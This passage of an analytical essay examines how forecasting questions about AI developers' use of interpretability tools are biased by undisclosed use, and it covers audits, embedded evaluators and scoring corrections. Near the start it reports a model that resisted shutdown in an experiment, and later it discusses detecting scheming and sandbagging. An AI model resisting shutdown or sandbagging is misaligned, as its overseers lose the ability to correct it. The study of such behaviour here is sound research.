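The best-known case is Google DeepMind's loss of confidence in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025. Neel Nanda, a founder of mechanistic interpretability who leads DeepMind's team in the field, discussed it in an interview Robert Wiblin recorded that July. According to the summary published with the interview, SAEs had been the field's biggest bet and hadn't lived up to expectations, while simple probes had outperformed more complex techniques. Nanda also no longer expected researchers to reach a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking in time to matter.

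Nanda also described a project in which interpretability tools were unnecessary. His team wanted to know why a model had resisted being shut down in an experiment. They first read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared. The project ended there, which Nanda called "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques". System cards rarely include cases like this, although forecasters could learn a good deal from how often they happen.

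By January 2026, Google had probes running in Gemini, and Anthropic was still using SAE features that spring. A forecaster who took Nanda's remarks as bad news for interpretability in general would have been wrong about probes at Google, Nanda's own company, and about SAEs at Anthropic. Published failures are valuable evidence, but each applies to a particular tool, task and team.

### Who can check?

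Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of the most advanced developers. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more widely at the organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which aren't yet feasible, auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

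An AAL-1 auditor checking a live probe might read the company's internal description of it. An AAL-2 auditor might also inspect the code and interview the engineers who maintain it, and an AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that someone had switched the probe on just for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since companies keep changing their systems. An audit in March would therefore be modest evidence that the probe was still in use in December.

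Outside reviews of this kind began with Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw an unredacted version and judged that Anthropic had, on the whole, represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on the risks of automating AI research in another Anthropic report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

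An outside reviewer can publicly disagree with a developer, but METR's verdicts don't confirm any use of an interpretability tool. METR was judging whether the evidence supported a conclusion about risk, and a reviewer can do that without checking whether a particular probe was running. To look for confirmation of use, a resolver would need to search the full reviews, including the appendices in which METR explains what it received. Outside reviews also aren't automatic. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one of the August 2026 report but hadn't.

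METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* matters more for the question about Meta, because Meta took part along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. METR tested internal models and examined non-public evidence about how the companies control their AI agents. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of the announcement, the companies had no editorial control but could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, it left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. That is reassuring about the conclusions, but METR could still have learned of a probe, thought it unimportant to the overall risk and had no permission to mention it.

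Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could learn much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to them in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the terms of publication, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may comment publicly on any redaction.

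A month later, OpenAI announced four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower, judging by Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and news reports from ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and UA.News (*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

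| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Its assessments, without prior approval; Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Code, datasets, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Its conclusions and the limits of its work; OpenAI may restrict the supporting evidence |
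| Transluce, at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations, during six weeks on site | Its independent findings on those evaluations |
| METR, at OpenAI | Material for two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Public reporting planned |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Its findings, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

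METR's position at Anthropic is the best one for settling a forecast. METR could find out whether Claude's "safety classifiers" take text or activations as input, and Anthropic's right to redact architecture details would probably cover a probe's design but not its existence. UA.News reports that evaluators on Anthropic's lowest access tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

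At OpenAI, an evaluator would have trouble learning about a probe outside the agreed scope. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx's complaints that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised, which seems right, at least on access.

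Goodfire is unusual because it specialises in interpretability. Anthropic took logit diff amplification from Goodfire's research. At OpenAI, Goodfire is to analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, which very likely means reading their activations. If OpenAI changes a training run because of what Goodfire finds, that would be a use at the level of intervention, and the documents so far contain no clear case of one. But Goodfire would be reporting on its own work, so a resolver should treat its report as good first-hand evidence, not as independent confirmation.

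All of these announcements describe plans and terms of access. None confirms that a developer has used an interpretability tool on a released model.

### A scale of evidence

The scale below ranks statements by how well they support a claim of use. It doesn't rank the uses themselves, since a research experiment can be much better documented than a live monitor.

| Grade | Evidence | Example | What it supports |
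|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A passing or ambiguous remark | xAI's "input filters" | Further searching, but no resolution |
| 2 | Research on the developer's own models | Anthropic's papers on probe-based classifiers | Research only |
| 3 | An explicit statement of use with few details | Probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini" | Some use at the stated level by the date of publication |
| 4 | A detailed account that names the tool, the released model and the results | Steering in the Sonnet 4.5 card | Use on that model, at least once |
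| 5 | The same use in several successive documents, or an explicit statement of standing practice | SAE features in Anthropic's cards, in part | A routine, on the developer's word |
| 6 | An outsider with non-public access confirms the tool, the model and the date | No clear public case | A use that doesn't depend on the developer's word |
| 7 | An outsider confirms the use repeatedly, or from records that cover the whole period | No clear public case | An independently confirmed routine |

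An outsider's statement belongs in grade 6 only if the outsider checked the use. Even an independent reviewer adds little evidence by repeating the company's description, so the statement should keep the grade of its original source.

Anthropic's use of SAE features in release assessment comes closest to grade 5. The features appear in its work on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, over about seven months. Before calling this routine, a resolver would still have to check whether Anthropic also used the features on the models released in between, and whether it used them for the same purpose each time. Google's live probes stay at grade 3, because the paper's detailed results come from offline experiments. Grade 3 would be enough to resolve whether Google had ever monitored Gemini's users with a probe, but not whether it was still doing so a year later.

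## How strongly does undisclosed use push the answer toward no?

If Meta monitors users' traffic with probes but never discloses it, the question about Meta will probably resolve "no", even if the resolver reads carefully. False noes like this are probably more common than false yeses, where a question resolves "yes" although the use never occurred.

### A model of wrong resolutions

The formula needs three probabilities:

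- p is the probability that the developer really uses the tool in the way the question describes.
- d is the disclosure rate, the probability that the developer publishes a real use in a qualifying source before the question's cut-off.
- f is the probability that the question resolves "yes" if the use did not occur, for example because a resolver mistakes an offline experiment for live monitoring.

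A question can resolve "yes" because the use occurred and the developer disclosed it, which has probability p × d. It can also resolve "yes" by mistake although the use never occurred, which has probability (1 − p) × f. The total is

P(yes) = pd + (1 − p)f

Nobody has measured these probabilities for interpretability tools, so all the inputs below are illustrative. With p = 0.7, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the chance of a "yes" is 0.42 + 0.015, or 43.5%. The question would probably resolve "no" even though the use has a 70% chance of occurring.

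Suppose there are 1,000 such questions. The developer uses the tool in 700 of them and discloses it in 420, which leaves 280 false noes. The developer doesn't use the tool in the other 300, but resolvers wrongly answer "yes" to 15 of them. In total, 97% of the 435 yeses are correct, and about half of the 565 noes are wrong. Someone who gave Meta a 70% chance of using probes before the resolution should still give it about a 50% chance after a "no".

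| Disclosure rate (d) | Chance of a "yes" | Chance that the use occurred, given a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22.5% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 43.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 64.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 0% |

Under the unravelling argument, silence is a sign of non-use, which amounts to claiming that d is close to 1. Even if d were 0.9, one "no" in five would be false.

If a use is very rare, the question can resolve "yes" too often rather than "no", because there are few real cases to miss and many opportunities for a false yes. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the two errors cancel out when p is about 11%. Below that, the bias is toward "yes". For example, a use with a 5% chance of occurring has nearly an 8% chance of a "yes". Forecasts about circuit analysis on live traffic may be in this range, but forecasts about probes probably aren't.

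The formula also assumes that resolvers treat silence as a "no". If they voided every question on which the developer had published nothing, the bias would reverse. Developers rarely announce that they don't use a tool, so nearly all the remaining questions would resolve "yes".

### Working backwards from a forecast

A reader who knows P(yes), d and f can rearrange the formula to recover the probability of real use:

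p = (P(yes) − f) / (d − f)

For the example above, this gives (0.435 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.7. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for screening tests. A test that misses some infections and wrongly flags some healthy people distorts estimates of how common a disease is, just as a search of published documents distorts estimates of how common the use of probes is. In medical terms, d is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. The 50% chance that a "no" is correct is the test's negative predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this value.

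Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey of pregnant people in East Africa. Of the 225 who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and had been negative for 31 of 32 people without HIV. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. HIV was rare enough in this group that false positives outnumbered missed infections, just as false yeses outnumber missed cases when a use of interpretability is rare.

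The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because only 32 people in the validation study were free of HIV. A forecaster who wants to correct for undisclosed use is in a much worse position, because no one has done a validation study of system cards.

The answer therefore depends heavily on d. Suppose a forecasting platform shows 30% for the Meta question and f is 0.05. The implied chance of real use is then 33% if d is 0.8, 45% if d is 0.6, and 71% if d is 0.4. The correction fails when d equals f, because the question is then equally likely to resolve "yes" with or without real use. It is also unreliable when d and f are close. If d is 0.1 and f is 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the forecast changes the estimate by 20 points.

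The correction sometimes produces an impossible result, which means that either the forecast is too high or the assumed error rates are wrong. For example, a forecast of 65% with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05 implies a 109% chance of use.

### Questions about several developers

The wording of a question can make the bias much smaller or much larger. Take three developers who act independently, each with p = 0.7, d = 0.6 and f = 0. The chance that at least one uses probes is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. Each has a 42% chance of both using and disclosing them, so the chance that the question resolves "yes" is 1 − 0.58³, or 80%. One disclosure is enough for a "yes", even if the other developers stay silent.

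The chance that all three use probes is 0.7³, or 34%, but the chance of a "yes" is 0.42³, or 7%. A single undisclosed use produces a false no, so the effective disclosure rate for this question is 0.6³, or about 22%. The claim that at least two of the three developers use probes falls in between. It is true 78% of the time and resolves "yes" 38% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read each other's papers, so if one finds that probes work, the others are more likely to adopt them. Their disclosures may also be linked, since they face the same laws and can see what competitors publish. The table compares the two extremes, where developers either act independently or all do the same thing.

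| Use | Disclosure | At least one: true | At least one: resolves yes | All three: true | All three: resolves yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 97% | 80% | 34% | 7% |
| Identical | Independent | 70% | 66% | 70% | 15% |
| Independent | Identical | 97% | 58% | 34% | 21% |
| Identical | Identical | 70% | 42% | 70% | 42% |

Linked disclosure removes most of the protection that "at least one" offers against a wrong "no", because the developers may all stay silent together. It also makes "all three" easier to confirm, because they may all disclose together. In the last row, asking about three developers is the same as asking about one. The real situation presumably lies between these rows, so a forecaster who assumes independence will be too confident that an "at least one" question resolves correctly.

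False yeses, by contrast, are more likely on "at least one" questions than on "all three" questions. If f is 0.05 for each of the three developers and none uses probes, an "at least one" question has a 14% chance of resolving "yes", because any of them could have published something misleading. For "all three", that chance is close to zero. A question about many developers therefore needs a stricter standard of evidence when one developer's use is enough for a "yes".

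### Disclosures that arrive late

Some false noes come from developers that disclose a use only after the deadline. The number of these false noes depends on when uses start and on the disclosure lag, the time between the start of a use and its first qualifying publication.

Suppose a question covers 24 months, uses are equally likely to start at any point in that period, and all of them are eventually disclosed. Suppose also that the lag before disclosure follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 9 months, so an undisclosed use has the same chance of being disclosed each month. A use that starts u months before the deadline then has a probability of 1 − e^(−u/9) of being public in time. This is 93% for a use that starts in the first days of the period and 11% for one that starts a month before the deadline.

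The average over all possible starting times is

share disclosed by the deadline = 1 − (9/24) × (1 − e^(−24/9)) ≈ 65%

About a third of the uses would therefore count as noes even though every developer was willing to disclose them. A grace period of g months, in which new publications can still show that a use began before the deadline, changes the formula to

share disclosed = 1 − (9/24) × (e^(−g/9) − e^(−(24 + g)/9))

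| Grace period | Share of uses disclosed in time |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 6 months | 82% |
| 12 months | 91% |
| 24 months | 98% |

The first six months recover about half of the missing cases, and each later month recovers fewer. Grace periods don't help detect uses that developers never disclose. If only 60% of uses ever become public, then d is 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39, at the deadline and about 0.54 after 12 months. With p = 0.7 and f = 0.05, the chance of a "yes" rises from 29% to 40%, which is still far below 70%.

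If adoption speeds up, the deadline problem gets worse because more of the uses are recent. If every use started in the second year of the period, only 45% would be public by the deadline, but a 12-month grace period would raise the share to 85%. The exponential distribution is also too smooth, because disclosures tend to cluster around model releases.

Public health agencies have a similar problem with late reports of disease. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, a paper on HIV surveillance in Europe, describes how agencies estimate the distribution of delays, calculate what share of cases has been reported by a given date, and scale up the incomplete count to match. However, analysts can't estimate the delays from the data alone if the delays may change in any way over time, so they have to assume, for example, that the delays stay constant. That assumption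 would be doubtful for AI developers, which face new disclosure laws almost every year.

Estimates of the lag based on known cases would also be too low. A researcher who calculated the average lag in early 2029 from all the disclosed uses since 2027 would miss the slow disclosures. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020, when the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms appeared to be 3.49 days. After a correction for people who had not yet developed symptoms, it was 4.69 days. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the error can reach 50%.

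Looking only at disclosed uses would greatly understate the lag here too. If the true mean lag is 9 months, the uses disclosed by the end of a 24-month period have an average lag of only about 5 months. A question writer who treated 5 months as the true mean would expect 79% of uses to be public by the deadline instead of 65%, and might decide that a grace period wasn't worth adding.

The case for expecting shorter lags seems stronger for capabilities than for probes. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from an AI safety organisation, considers how to judge Anthropic's forecast of very capable AI. It warns that companies could delay a judgement based on public evidence by keeping their best systems internal, but still expects strong public evidence soon after such systems exist. That seems reasonable for capabilities, since companies want to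 sell them and customers notice them. Outsiders have much less to notice when a company uses a probe, because a user whose request is blocked usually can't tell whether the safeguard read activations or text.

### What the bias does to scores

Wrong resolutions also distort forecasters' scores. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the question resolves "yes" and 0.49 if it resolves "no".

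In the example with p = 0.7 and a 43.5% chance of a "yes", a forecaster who reports the true 70% has an expected score of

0.435 × 0.09 + 0.565 × 0.49 = 0.316

A forecaster who instead predicts the resolution and reports 43.5% has an expected score of 0.246. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% always scores 0.25, which is still better than the expected score of the forecaster who correctly puts the probability of adoption at 70%. If the resolution were always correct, the 70% forecast would have an expected score of 0.21.

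Better information can make the penalty larger. Suppose a forecaster works out from job advertisements and conference talks that Meta is certainly using probes, and reports 100%. With d = 0.6, the question still has a 40% chance of resolving "no", so the expected score is 0.4, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. Under the logarithmic score, another common measure, the penalty for forecasting 100% would be infinite if the question resolved "no".

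In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) analyse a simpler version of this problem. In their model, resolvers get a fixed share of answers wrong, equally often in both directions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster can then improve their expected logarithmic score by never reporting a probability too close to 0 or 1, so the scoring rule no longer serves its purpose of making honest reporting the best strategy. If 5% of resolutions are wrong, the best limits are about 9% and 91%.

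Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved with an AI search tool. In the example with 1,000 questions, 29.5% of the resolutions are wrong, mostly because undisclosed use was resolved as "no". Limiting extreme forecasts isn't enough to correct for this. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the chance that a question resolves "yes" is between 5% and 60% whatever the developer does, so a forecaster who wants a good score should never report more than 60%.

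Undisclosed use may also lead forecasters to avoid a question. The best expected Brier score on a question is b(1 − b), where b is the chance of a "yes", and it is worst at 50%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters who want to keep a low average should skip questions too close to even odds. A forecaster with an average of 0.22 would gain by answering a question with a 70% chance of a "yes", where the expected score is 0.21. Undisclosed use lowers that chance to 43.5% and raises the expected score to 0.246, so the same forecaster should skip the question. The platform would then lose good forecasters on questions where public evidence is thin.

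### Can forecasters price it in?

An experienced forecaster might reply that none of this is a problem. The resolution criteria are public and everyone knows that developers don't disclose everything, so a competent forecaster multiplies by d before answering, and someone who reports 70% has forecast the wrong event.

This is mostly right as a defence of the scores. If all forecasters know the criteria, those who estimate both adoption and disclosure well will score better, which is fair. But most people who look up the Meta question want to know about Meta's safety practices, and the single number they see combines a belief about adoption with a belief about disclosure.

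For example, one forecaster thinks Meta is 90% likely to use probes and 30% likely to disclose them if it does. Another puts these probabilities at 30% and 90%. With f = 0, both report 27%. Their estimates of adoption differ by 60 percentage points, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two forecasts or their average.

Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. If the forecast rises from 30% to 40% after a new law passes, forecasters may expect more use of probes or only more disclosure. Resolved questions have the same problem. If actual use stays at 70% while the disclosure rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of questions that resolve "yes" doubles from 28% to 56%, which a historian of AI safety could easily mistake for wider adoption.

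A platform could try to remove the bias from the scores instead, so that forecasters could safely report p. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a method for outcomes with known error rates. Let B₁ be the Brier score a forecast would get if the true answer were yes, and B₀ the score if it were no. The corrected scores are

after a "yes": [(1 − f)B₁ − (1 − d)B₀] / (d − f)

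after a "no": [dB₀ − fB₁] / (d − f)

With the illustrative inputs, a 70% forecast scores −0.20 after a "yes" and 0.53 after a "no". The expected score is 0.21, the same as with perfect resolutions, and honest reporting is again the best strategy.

The method makes each score depend more on luck. The gap between the two possible results grows from 0.40 to 0.73, and it would grow further if d were closer to f. The extra luck averages out over hundreds of questions, but there may only be a few dozen about interpretability. The method also works only if the platform knows d and f. If an organiser guessed d wrongly, the scores would still reward inaccurate forecasts, but the error would be different.

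### How could anyone measure the disclosure rate?

Collecting known uses and checking how many the developers disclosed would overstate d, because undisclosed uses are less likely to be known. If developers have used probes in 20 products and disclosed 12 of them, an outsider who counts disclosures finds only those 12 and gets a rate of 100%, as they would whatever the true rate was. Leaks and court cases would add a few undisclosed uses, but the estimate would still be too high. A collection of known uses can still show which ones a search limited to system cards would miss. Google, for example, described its Gemini probes in a research paper.

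Undisclosed use can be estimated with capture–recapture, a method that infers the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose system cards reveal 12 uses, papers and blog posts reveal 10, and 6 appear in both. The cards contain 60% of the uses in the papers and posts. If they also contain 60% of all uses, there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16 different uses, so 80% of all uses would have been disclosed.

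The calculation assumes that a use appearing in one list is no more likely to appear in the other. That is almost certainly false for developers, because the same managers approve both kinds of document, and a company proud of a probe will mention it in both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem with hospital records, since the doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other registers. A positive link like this makes the estimated total too low, which would make the estimate of d too high.

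The errors can be very large. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) used lists from drug treatment services, a needle exchange and a criminal justice team to estimate how many people in Bristol injected drugs. The lists contained 2,450 people. Five statistical models fitted the overlaps between the lists equally well, but their estimates of the total ranged from 2,740 to 6,890, so the lists could have covered anywhere from 36% to 89% of the people who injected drugs.

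Jones and colleagues reached a final estimate of 2,770 after they removed direct referrals between services, removed long-term patients from the treatment list, accounted for unstable housing and added data on drug-related deaths. A researcher studying probes could also remove "referrals", for instance by excluding a paper found only because a system card cited it. But the researcher would have no equivalent of a death register, which records cases whether or not any service knew about them.

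Ecologists instead estimate how often they overlook a species by visiting many sites several times and comparing the visits on which they find it with those on which they don't. *The Bees among Us*, a study of solitary bees, uses the term "false absence" for a species that is present at a site but missing from a sample. Successive system cards from one developer are somewhat like repeated visits. With p = 0.7, f = 0 and a 60% chance that each card mentions a real use, the probability that the developer uses the tool falls to 48% after one card that doesn't mention it and to 2% after five.

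That last figure is valid only if each card is an independent chance of disclosure. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, a study of bird monitoring, notes that standard models of this kind assume no unexplained differences in detection between sites or visits. A bird that is quiet on one visit may sing on the next, but a developer that has decided not to discuss its monitors will leave them out of all five cards, so the chance that it uses them stays at 48%.

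A sudden increase in scrutiny might provide better evidence. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) studied companies that had been clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen. After Andersen's demise, these companies had to find new auditors, and they also came under closer scrutiny from regulators, investors and journalists. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that this turned up three times as much fraud as in other companies. If the former Andersen clients were otherwise similar, only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The true share may be lower, because even close scrutiny can miss some frauds. If it caught 80% of them, normal detection would be about 27%.

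A third is not a sensible value of d for probes, because companies try hard to hide fraud but have some reasons to advertise a safeguard. The same method could still be used to estimate d. If an embedded evaluator found six uses of interpretability tools at a developer that had published two of them, d for that developer would be at most a third. This comparison would be weaker than the one with Andersen's clients, who didn't choose to be investigated. Developers that volunteer for an evaluator are probably more open than the rest, so their disclosure rate would overstate the industry average.

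Liu and Chen also propose a way to estimate people's error rates without knowing the true answers. It uses how often pairs and triples of people agree across many questions, and a rough estimate of how often the true answer is yes. The method only works if people make their mistakes independently. Forecasters who all read the same system cards would miss the same undisclosed probes, so the method would underestimate their error rates.

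When there are no validation data, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the correction with a range of plausible error rates and discarding those that can't fit the results. This gives a lower limit on d, the probability that a developer who uses the tool discloses it. If 40% of a large set of similar questions resolve "yes" and false yeses are rare, d can't be much below 0.4, because a lower rate wouldn't produce that many yeses even if every developer used the tool. The results can't set an upper limit, because they would also fit if only 40% of developers used the tool and all of them disclosed it.

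## How can a question be written and resolved so that its answer holds up?

The writer of a forecasting question decides which documents count, how long to wait for them and how the question resolves if they never appear, but can't make Meta disclose its probes. People have been writing questions about interpretability since at least 2023, and most of the mistakes in them were avoidable.

### Questions that people have already asked

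Anyone can create a prediction market on the website Manifold, usually for play money, and the creator normally resolves it. One early market, *Will OpenAI give alignment researchers access to a model that is useful*, was about whether researchers would get access before 2025 to a model "intended to be useful for alignment research". After GPT-4 came out, a trader pointed out that it fitted the wording, since it could help a researcher write code or break down a project plan. The creator had meant a model built mainly for alignment research but hadn't written that down, and resolved the market "yes".

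The same trader suggested fourteen narrower questions and turned several into markets. Two of them concerned interpretability, and both resolved "no" for 2024.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable* could resolve "yes" only if OpenAI announced or confirmed that it had shared such a model with one of six named organisations, including Anthropic and Redwood Research. If there was only "credible evidence", such as a press report, the market would stay open for six more months (the date given, June 1, allowed only five) and then resolve at 50%. A "no" required that none of the organisations had received the weights. If OpenAI had shared the weights in secret, neither "yes" nor "no" would have been correct, because an organisation would have received them without OpenAI confirming it. By the time the market was due, the creator's account no longer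 existed, and a user had to ask the site's moderators to resolve it.

The other market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a technical report on a model designed for AI*, required a published report with benchmarks of the model's interpretability. This "no" is more trustworthy because OpenAI could not have met that condition without disclosing it. But the wording gave two deadlines, December 31, 2024 and January 1, 2025, and the market resolved on January 1, when a new report would still have counted. The creator also specified the acceptable benchmarks only in the comments.

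Manifold's *AI honesty #3* is much looser. It is about whether researchers will have interpretability tools for detecting deception by 2027, and traders have put the chance at 48%. The creator admits having no clear definition of "deceptive" and promises to be "fairly lax" about what counts. A tool with almost no false alarms would be enough for a "yes" if it caught 30% of deceptions but not if it caught 1%, and the creator doesn't say what would happen at 10%. The market has no named resolution source either. One trader declined to trade until the terms were clearer, which seems sensible.

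At the other extreme, one draft question in *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic* (2026) resolves "yes" only if a leading Western developer publishes, by July 1, 2027, an interpretability method that detects scheming in a flagship model with an AUROC of at least 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random deceptive case a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gets 0.5. System cards count as sources, and the question resolves "no" by default.

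That threshold is clear, but the other conditions are nearly impossible to meet. The scheming must have emerged from training and not from an instruction, so researchers would need a test set of spontaneous scheming by a flagship model. Another question on the same list is whether anyone will confirm even one case of spontaneous sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) by the end of 2027. The criteria also accept 95% accuracy on a balanced dataset in place of the AUROC, but the two are not equivalent. If the detector's scores for honest and deceptive cases follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to only about 88% accuracy.

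Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved* (2023) had the cleanest resolution. Neel Nanda had published a list of 200 research problems, and the market's creator promised to count how many of them an online tracker listed as having work from before 2025, with a second tracker as a fallback. The count was 28 or 29 depending on the tracker, and the market resolved at 14%, rounded down. But the title refers to problems solved, and a problem with existing work isn't necessarily solved. The count also misses any research that nobody added to the tracker.

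Other creators opened a market before they had worked out what would count. In Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs*, a trader asked whether modules found with sparse autoencoders qualify. Another Manifold market, closing at the end of 2026, requires a discovery inside a language model that reveals something about semantic representations "which we did not know in 2006". A trader there asked for one example of a behaviour whose explanation would resolve the market "yes". A third market, on whether researchers fully understand the 2019 model GPT-2, has no deadline and stays open until there is a broad consensus that they do, so it can never resolve "no".

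### Can a machine read the documents?

If Meta publishes twelve 200-page system cards by 2029, reading them at a minute a page will take 40 hours, so a resolver will want to give much of this work to a language model.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write and resolve questions about current events. Agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents rejected questions that were poor, ambiguous or hard for an agent to resolve, and 1,499 remained after the team removed duplicates. All had deadlines between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 on which they disagreed.

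An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The automated system had made four mistakes. It gave one false yes and one false no, and it failed to annul two of the three questions that the expert annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system's error rate is 4.9% and that 3.9% of its questions need annulling, compared with about 8% at Metaculus. With only 100 questions checked, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

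I would not expect system cards to go as well.

The team kept only the draft questions, about 11%, that an agent had rated "very certainly" resolvable by machine, so the error rate applies to questions that already looked easy to check. Two of the three annulments were necessary because the accepted sources never published the required data, and that risk is much bigger for a question about probes.

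The agents also had trouble extracting specific values from long PDFs and showing that something had not happened when the press wouldn't have covered it. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they treated a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened. That inference is fine for major events. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a grader marks a forecast of an AI incident with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage "Likely false" because there was no strong indication that it came true. The press would cover hundreds of deaths but probably not a new interpretability probe at Meta, so finding no reports of such a probe is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

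Agents can still help by searching for any description of a tool that reads activations, whatever its name, and giving a person the page and exact words to judge. Running several copies of one agent is a weak safeguard because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the study, the two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the one with different instructions on at least 100. A person resolving questions carefully with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average and up to 55 for the hardest questions.

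### Using a developer's own goals

Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve "no". Developers' goals are still tempting to write questions about, because some include a date.

Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Dario Amodei had set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027. A question with that wording would be too vague to resolve, because nobody can tell whether Anthropic detects "most" problems without knowing how many it has missed.

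Anthropic set a more specific goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap on February 19, 2026, with a target date of October 1. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company would use interpretability in its alignment assessments, aim for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and publish its findings in system cards or Risk Reports. It had only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts of the goal, compared with high confidence in the rest, and warned that the interpretability work might not be finished by a model's initial release date.

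On October 19, Anthropic (2026) retired the goal. It reported that evidence from interpretability is "featured in all recent system cards", but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. Anthropic didn't say in the update whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed. It marked several other goals "completed" but this one "retired". The roadmap no longer has a dated goal for interpretability.

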